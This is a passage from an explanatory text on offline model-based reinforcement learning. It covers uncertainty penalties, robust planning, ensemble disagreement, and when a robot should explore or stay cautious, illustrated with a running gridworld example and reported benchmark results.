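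On the shortcut, only the third move, into the opening, is doubtful. Let u be 0.5 for that move, meaning that the model may have misplaced up to half of the probability, and 0 for every other move. The third move has a discount of 0.81, so the shortcut is worth

0.59 − 0.81 × 0.5 × λ.

This falls to 0.39, the value of the door route, when λ is about 0.50. With a smaller λ the robot tries the shortcut, and with a larger one it uses the door.

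When the model misplaces a share u of the probability, it can inflate the value of the next state by at most u times the highest possible return. Setting λ to γ times that return makes the penalty at each step at least as large as the inflation, so a plan's penalised value never exceeds its real value. The planner picks the shortcut only if its penalised value is higher than the door route's, so it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the door route. In this example no return exceeds 1, so λ is 0.9 and the robot uses the door.

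The guarantee holds only if u is never too low, and nobody knows how to ensure that for a neural network. Yu and colleagues therefore used an estimate without guarantees and chose λ by hand. MOPO scored higher than MBPO, a similar method without a penalty, on 11 of 12 sets of recordings of simulated walking robots. A second test showed that a penalty can leave room for new behaviour. The recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the task was to run at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531, more than the best recorded run (2,312), while MBPO scored 14.

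### Ending the plan at the first unfamiliar step

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, replaced the gradual penalty with a strict limit. Their method changes the imagined world as follows:

1. Train several models on the same recordings.
2. For a given state and action, find the largest distance between any two of their predictions.
3. If this distance is above a threshold, move the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns −κ.
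4. Otherwise, use the predicted next state and the ordinary reward.

If the models disagree enough about the opening, the shortcut leads to HALT and the robot rejects it, even if the charger on the other side is worth a hundred times more. If they disagree slightly less, the planner deducts nothing. MOPO would let the robot take a small risk for a large reward, while MOReL forbids any step it classes as unknown.

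*MOReL* also reports that without this protection, performance on three of four simulated robots rose at first but could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of training, as the policy increasingly exploited the model. With HALT, performance rose steadily. Across 12 standard datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, although MOPO did better on all four datasets from HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

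*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined episodes in the same way but gives the final state a reward of 0. That would be enough to deter the robot, whose real routes all have positive values. If every move had a negative reward, though, ending the episode with a 0 could score higher than finishing the task, so κ would have to be large.

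### Planning for the worst model in a set

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single world model with a set of models that might be true. The planner chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

max over π of [min over models T in the set of J(π, T)],

where J is the expected return. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve this one state at a time, provided that the worst case for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. The value of a state is then

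V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over p of Σ p(s′)V(s′)],

where p ranges over the possible distributions of the next state s′.

Consider the robot when it has reached the middle row, next to the supposed opening. The charger is four moves away through the opening, which is worth 0.73, or eight moves away through the door, which is worth 0.48. Let the set contain every model in which the attempt fails with a probability of at most δ. If failing means bumping into a wall, the robot loses one move and can still use the door, which is then worth 0.43. The worst case for trying is

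0.73 × (1 − δ) + 0.43 × δ,

so the robot tries the opening unless δ is above 0.84. If failing means falling down a stairwell, the second term is 0, and the robot uses the door whenever δ is above 0.34. At a δ of 0.5, it risks the bump but not the fall. MOPO's penalty is the same in both cases, because it depends on how wrong the model may be and not on what the error would cost.

The drawback is that this planner assumes the worst at every step at once. Suppose each of ten moves could have a 5% chance of failing, and any failure makes the plan worthless. The robust value is then 60% of the original. It stays at 60% even if there is good evidence that only one move is risky, in which case the right figure would be 95%.

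### How a group of models can agree and be wrong

All these methods need an estimate of where the model is unreliable. They usually get it by measuring disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks learn similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions differ where there is too little data to rule out the alternatives.

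Disagreement among the networks is meant to measure uncertainty that more data would reduce, not randomness in the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO-style penalties in these terms. But the original MOPO used the largest spread that any one network predicted for the next state, which also grows with randomness. It would penalise a slippery floor even with an exact model of how slippery it was.

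The more serious weakness is that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. Write the error of network i as

b + eᵢ,

where b is common to all the networks and eᵢ is its own. The spread of the predictions depends only on the eᵢ. If three networks put a ball at 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 centimetres and it is really at 5, they differ by at most 0.2 but are all wrong by about 5.

The robot that walks into the wall is an example. If all its networks trained mostly on open floor, they could all predict that "right" moves it one cell to the right, even at the wall. Their disagreement would be 0, so the penalty would be 0 for any λ.

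In the ensembles that Lutter and colleagues tested, all the networks were trained on the same data, only in a different order. Averaging the predicted reward over the ensemble doubled the reward on the ball-and-cup task and added up to 20% on others. But the planner still found plans in which the ball passed through the cup or the humanoid floated. Penalizing disagreement between the networks is a stronger safeguard than averaging, but it would not have helped where they agreed.

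### Penalties in current world models

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, entirely on imagined experience from a model trained on recordings. The model has five output networks, and the penalty is λ times the variance of their predictions. This variance rose with the true error as the model predicted further ahead, which is good evidence that it was a useful signal here. However, all five use the same underlying network, so they could share its mistakes.

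The policy worked well only when λ was between 0.5 and 2.0. At 0.5 or below, it earned high rewards in the model but often could not walk steadily, or at all, outside the model. At 2.0 or above, it became too cautious and kept to familiar movements.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, tested penalties applied during planning instead of training. They used LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method and predicted the result of each plan four times, with different random parts of the network switched off. The planner then multiplied the disagreement among the four predictions by a weight and added it to the plan's cost. They ran 5,000 episodes for each setting. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for some of the weights they tried.

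| Task | Weight | Change | Larger weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 20 | +2.4 | 50 | +3.3 |
| Cube | 10 | +1.9 | 20 | +1.4 |
| PushT | 3 | +1.4 | 50 | −4.5 |
| TwoRoom | 20 | −4.7 | 50 | −13.4 |

The gains are small, and the losses are larger. The gains also come from the more favourable weights, so a planner whose weight was set in advance might gain less. Zhang and colleagues could not tell why the tasks differ, because both the environment and the training data change from one task to the next. Their four predictions also come from a single trained network, so they are likely to share errors.

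Some planners are designed to avoid setting a penalty weight for each task. Spieler and Behnke scale the penalty to the size of the predicted values, while *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) scales it to the amount of disagreement the planner has recently encountered. Zhang and colleagues point out a risk in scaling to the predicted values. If every plan is worth about 100 and the best is only 1 better than the others, a penalty of a few per cent of the value outweighs the difference that should decide the choice.

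A penalty may help more when the planner produces training targets than when it chooses real actions. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) applies one when it replans from stored states to produce training targets. On four simulated humanoid tasks, also applying it to the agent's real actions did not improve results, possibly because a bad real action produces data that corrects the model, while a bad training target only spreads the error.

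### Uncertainty is not the same as danger

A planner that avoids uncertain predictions may still choose a dangerous plan. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that crosses a 10-metre square among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot senses distances in 32 directions but cannot see everything. The planner compared 50 action sequences by their predicted distance to the goal plus a weighted penalty. Without the penalty, the robot collided in 26% of 200 episodes.

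| Penalty based on | Collisions, weight 1 | Collisions, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 30% | 34% |
| Network trained on past collisions | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to a collision | 12% | 11% |
| Predicted distance to the nearest obstacle | 4% | 1% |

The correlation between disagreement and the robot's closeness to a collision was below 0.15. A model can predict with high confidence that the robot will hit a wall, yet make uncertain predictions about an empty area. Wang argues that the penalty pushed the robot out of unpredictable open areas and towards obstacles. With 200 episodes per setting, the rise from 26% to 34% may be partly chance, but the penalty clearly did not make the robot safer.

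Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the agent cannot see everything and where a small difference in position can turn a safe result into a collision. In fully visible tasks with smooth movement, disagreement penalties work better. The table reports only collisions, and a robot can avoid collisions without reaching its goal. Wang recommends the smallest weight that makes the robot safe enough, because with larger weights it reaches its goal less often.

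### Short predictions and frequent replanning

An agent can also limit model error without estimating uncertainty, by keeping its predictions short. MBPO and MOPO start each imagined trip from a real recorded state and predict only a few steps. In the earlier example with a 1-centimetre error per step and L = 1.2, the total error can reach 187 centimetres after twenty steps but only about 7 after five. Because the starting states come from all parts of the recordings, the agent can still practise the last moves of a long task.

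The safe horizon could set the length of these trips if the model's true error were known. As with any short horizon, the agent would rely on its value function for later steps, and shortening the trips would not remove large local errors such as the false step through the wall.

Frequent replanning also keeps accumulated errors small, but many tests allow little of it. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), planners carried out 25 actions before searching again and could take at most 50, so each could correct its course only once. Replanning every five actions would allow nine corrections but require five times as many searches.

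### Keeping plans close to the recordings

A planner can also avoid the model's unreliable predictions by searching only near action sequences that people or other agents have recorded. Pham and Bera show why this might help. In one PushT search with LeWorldModel, the cross-entropy method found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, lower than the expert's 4.75. But its largest action was 2.3 times as large as the expert's, and the plan as a whole was far from the expert's.

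Their own planner starts with a sequence suggested by a network trained on recordings, improves it by following the slope of the cost, and then reduces any action that is too large to the allowed range. It adds a second cost that compares a numerical description of the predicted state, such as positions, with the same description of the goal. Across four tasks with 100 trials each, it succeeded 94.8% of the time on average, compared with 77.5% for the cross-entropy method.

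Most of the gain came from parts of the planner other than the second cost. In a smaller test with 50 trials per task, the cross-entropy method averaged 77.0%, the new planner without the second cost averaged 91.0%, and the full version averaged 96.5%. The better starting point probably helped a lot, as warm starts did for other planners, but Pham and Bera did not test it separately from the new search method.

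Only the shortness of the search keeps this planner near its starting point. Doubling the search from ten rounds to twenty lowered average success from 96.5% to 91.0%, mostly because of one task. Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case with DINO-WM on the Wall task. Success peaked at 57.6% after 11 rounds of the cross-entropy method and fell to 35.6% after 30, while the predicted cost kept improving. Averaging five varied predictions for each plan raised success after 30 rounds to 50.8%, but required five times the computation per round.

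Stopping the search early would have worked better on Wall, but the predicted cost does not reliably indicate when to stop. A rule that stopped when the predicted cost no longer improved let the search run for 29 rounds on average, because that cost kept falling as the plans got worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the predicted cost can always stop in the best round, since two tasks can have identical predicted costs in every round but different best stopping points.

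*CriticJEPA* (2026) gives the world model's errors less opportunity to affect the plan by having other networks propose plans and using the model only to choose among them. It does this at every level of a hierarchical planner, whereas the restricted search in Hi-LeWM still adjusts recorded macro-actions.

### What caution costs

All these methods discard some good plans. Kidambi and colleagues note that MOReL may class a step as unknown even though the model predicts it correctly, because the method can only trust predictions it has evidence for. With enough data and a perfect search, they show that the return lost to caution is at most

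(2R / (1 − γ)) × (average of γ^T),

where R is the largest possible reward and T is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. With γ = 0.9, the second factor is 0.81 if that happens after two steps and about 0.005 if it happens after fifty. Some of this loss is unavoidable. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from fixed recordings can do much better.

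MOPO did worse than MBPO, which lacks MOPO's penalty, on one of its 12 datasets, scoring 23.7 to MBPO's 56.0. That dataset mixed recordings of a fully trained one-legged hopper with recordings of a partly trained one. The results varied so much between training runs that chance may explain the gap.

Caution does the most harm when the only way to the goal is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues created this situation in TwoRoom by removing every training episode that entered one corner and then placing the goals there. The success rate was 37.2%, compared with 87.2% for a model trained with the same amount of data removed at random. Penalizing disagreement did not consistently help, because the agent had to enter the corner to succeed.

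Updating the model during the test, by training it on what actually happened as the agent moved around, raised success to 56.0%. In a control version, the researchers shuffled the outcomes so that they no longer matched the actions, and success still rose to 46.4%. About half of the gain may therefore come from something other than learning the correct transitions, such as information about which states the agent visits.

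An agent that always avoids the corner never collects this data, so the penalty there stays high, much as an underestimated state stays underestimated.

### Cautious in imagination, curious in reality

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, addressed this by using the same uncertainty estimate in opposite ways. Their method is an addition to Dyna-style agents. Before each action, real or imagined, it does the following:

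1. Draw a few candidate actions from the current policy.
2. Use the world model to predict several steps beyond each one.
3. Add up the predicted rewards r and the ensemble's disagreement u over those steps.
4. Take the candidate with the highest Σr + αΣu.

α is negative in imagination, so the agent mostly trains on experience the model can predict well. In the real environment α is positive, so the agent seeks out states where the predicted reward is high but which the model can't yet predict well.

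With the earlier discounted values and a weight of 1, the robot's shortcut is worth 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 in imagination, so the robot trains on the door route. When the robot acts in the real world, the disagreement is added instead of subtracted. The shortcut is then worth 0.59 + 0.41 = 1.00, so the robot goes to look. The disagreement shrinks whatever it finds. If the opening is real, the robot can use it in imagination too, and if not, the model stops predicting it.

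The researchers added COPlanner to MBPO and DreamerV3 and trained each version eight times. Average performance rose by 16.9% and 32.8% on two sets of tasks with MBPO, and by 9.6% on image-based tasks with DreamerV3. On one walking task, the agent needed about 60,000 real steps instead of 100,000 to reach the same score. However, the extra planning takes more computing time.

In tests on four tasks, combining curiosity and caution worked best, but curiosity contributed more. The real-world bonus alone clearly improved results on all four. The imagined penalty alone helped less, and on the harder image-based tasks it sometimes slowed early learning or stopped the agent from learning the task at all.

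The bonus for disagreement is useful only if the agent can learn from what it finds. When Zhang and colleagues added it to planners with fixed models, success fell on all four tasks, by 3.5 to 54.7 points at a weight of 10. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings may still benefit, because it can learn where things are without changing its model. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses disagreement to guide exploration in that setting.

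### When trying is too dangerous

Whether the robot should try the opening depends on what happens if the opening isn't there. The table shows how likely the opening must be to make trying it worthwhile, for a robot that makes one trip to the charger and for one that makes ten.

| If there is no opening | One trip | Ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| The robot bumps into a wall and uses the door | 16% | 2% |
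| The robot falls down a stairwell and is destroyed | 66% | 66% |

A bump wastes one move, and the robot can use what it has learned on every later trip, so over ten trips even a small chance of a shortcut is worth testing. A fall rules out any later trips, so planning for more of them doesn't make the risk of falling any more worthwhile.

COPlanner's bonus depends only on disagreement and predicted reward, so it is the same in both cases. This did no harm in COPlanner's tests, which were all in simulation, where a robot that falls over can start again. A real robot needs separate information about danger. Wang's collision predictor is one source, but it was trained on recorded collisions, and nobody can collect many examples of a robot being destroyed.

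The survey *World Models* describes another option, in which the agent has to satisfy safety constraints even when its model is wrong.

*World Models* (2026) covers a method in which the policy must keep the probability of harm low and sets its safety margin according to the model's estimated uncertainty. That margin will be too small wherever the model is confident but wrong.

If a mistake could be fatal and the uncertainty is high, the robot should use the door until it has more evidence, gathered safely. It could point a camera at the dark patch from the next cell, or a person could check the wall and add the result to the training data.
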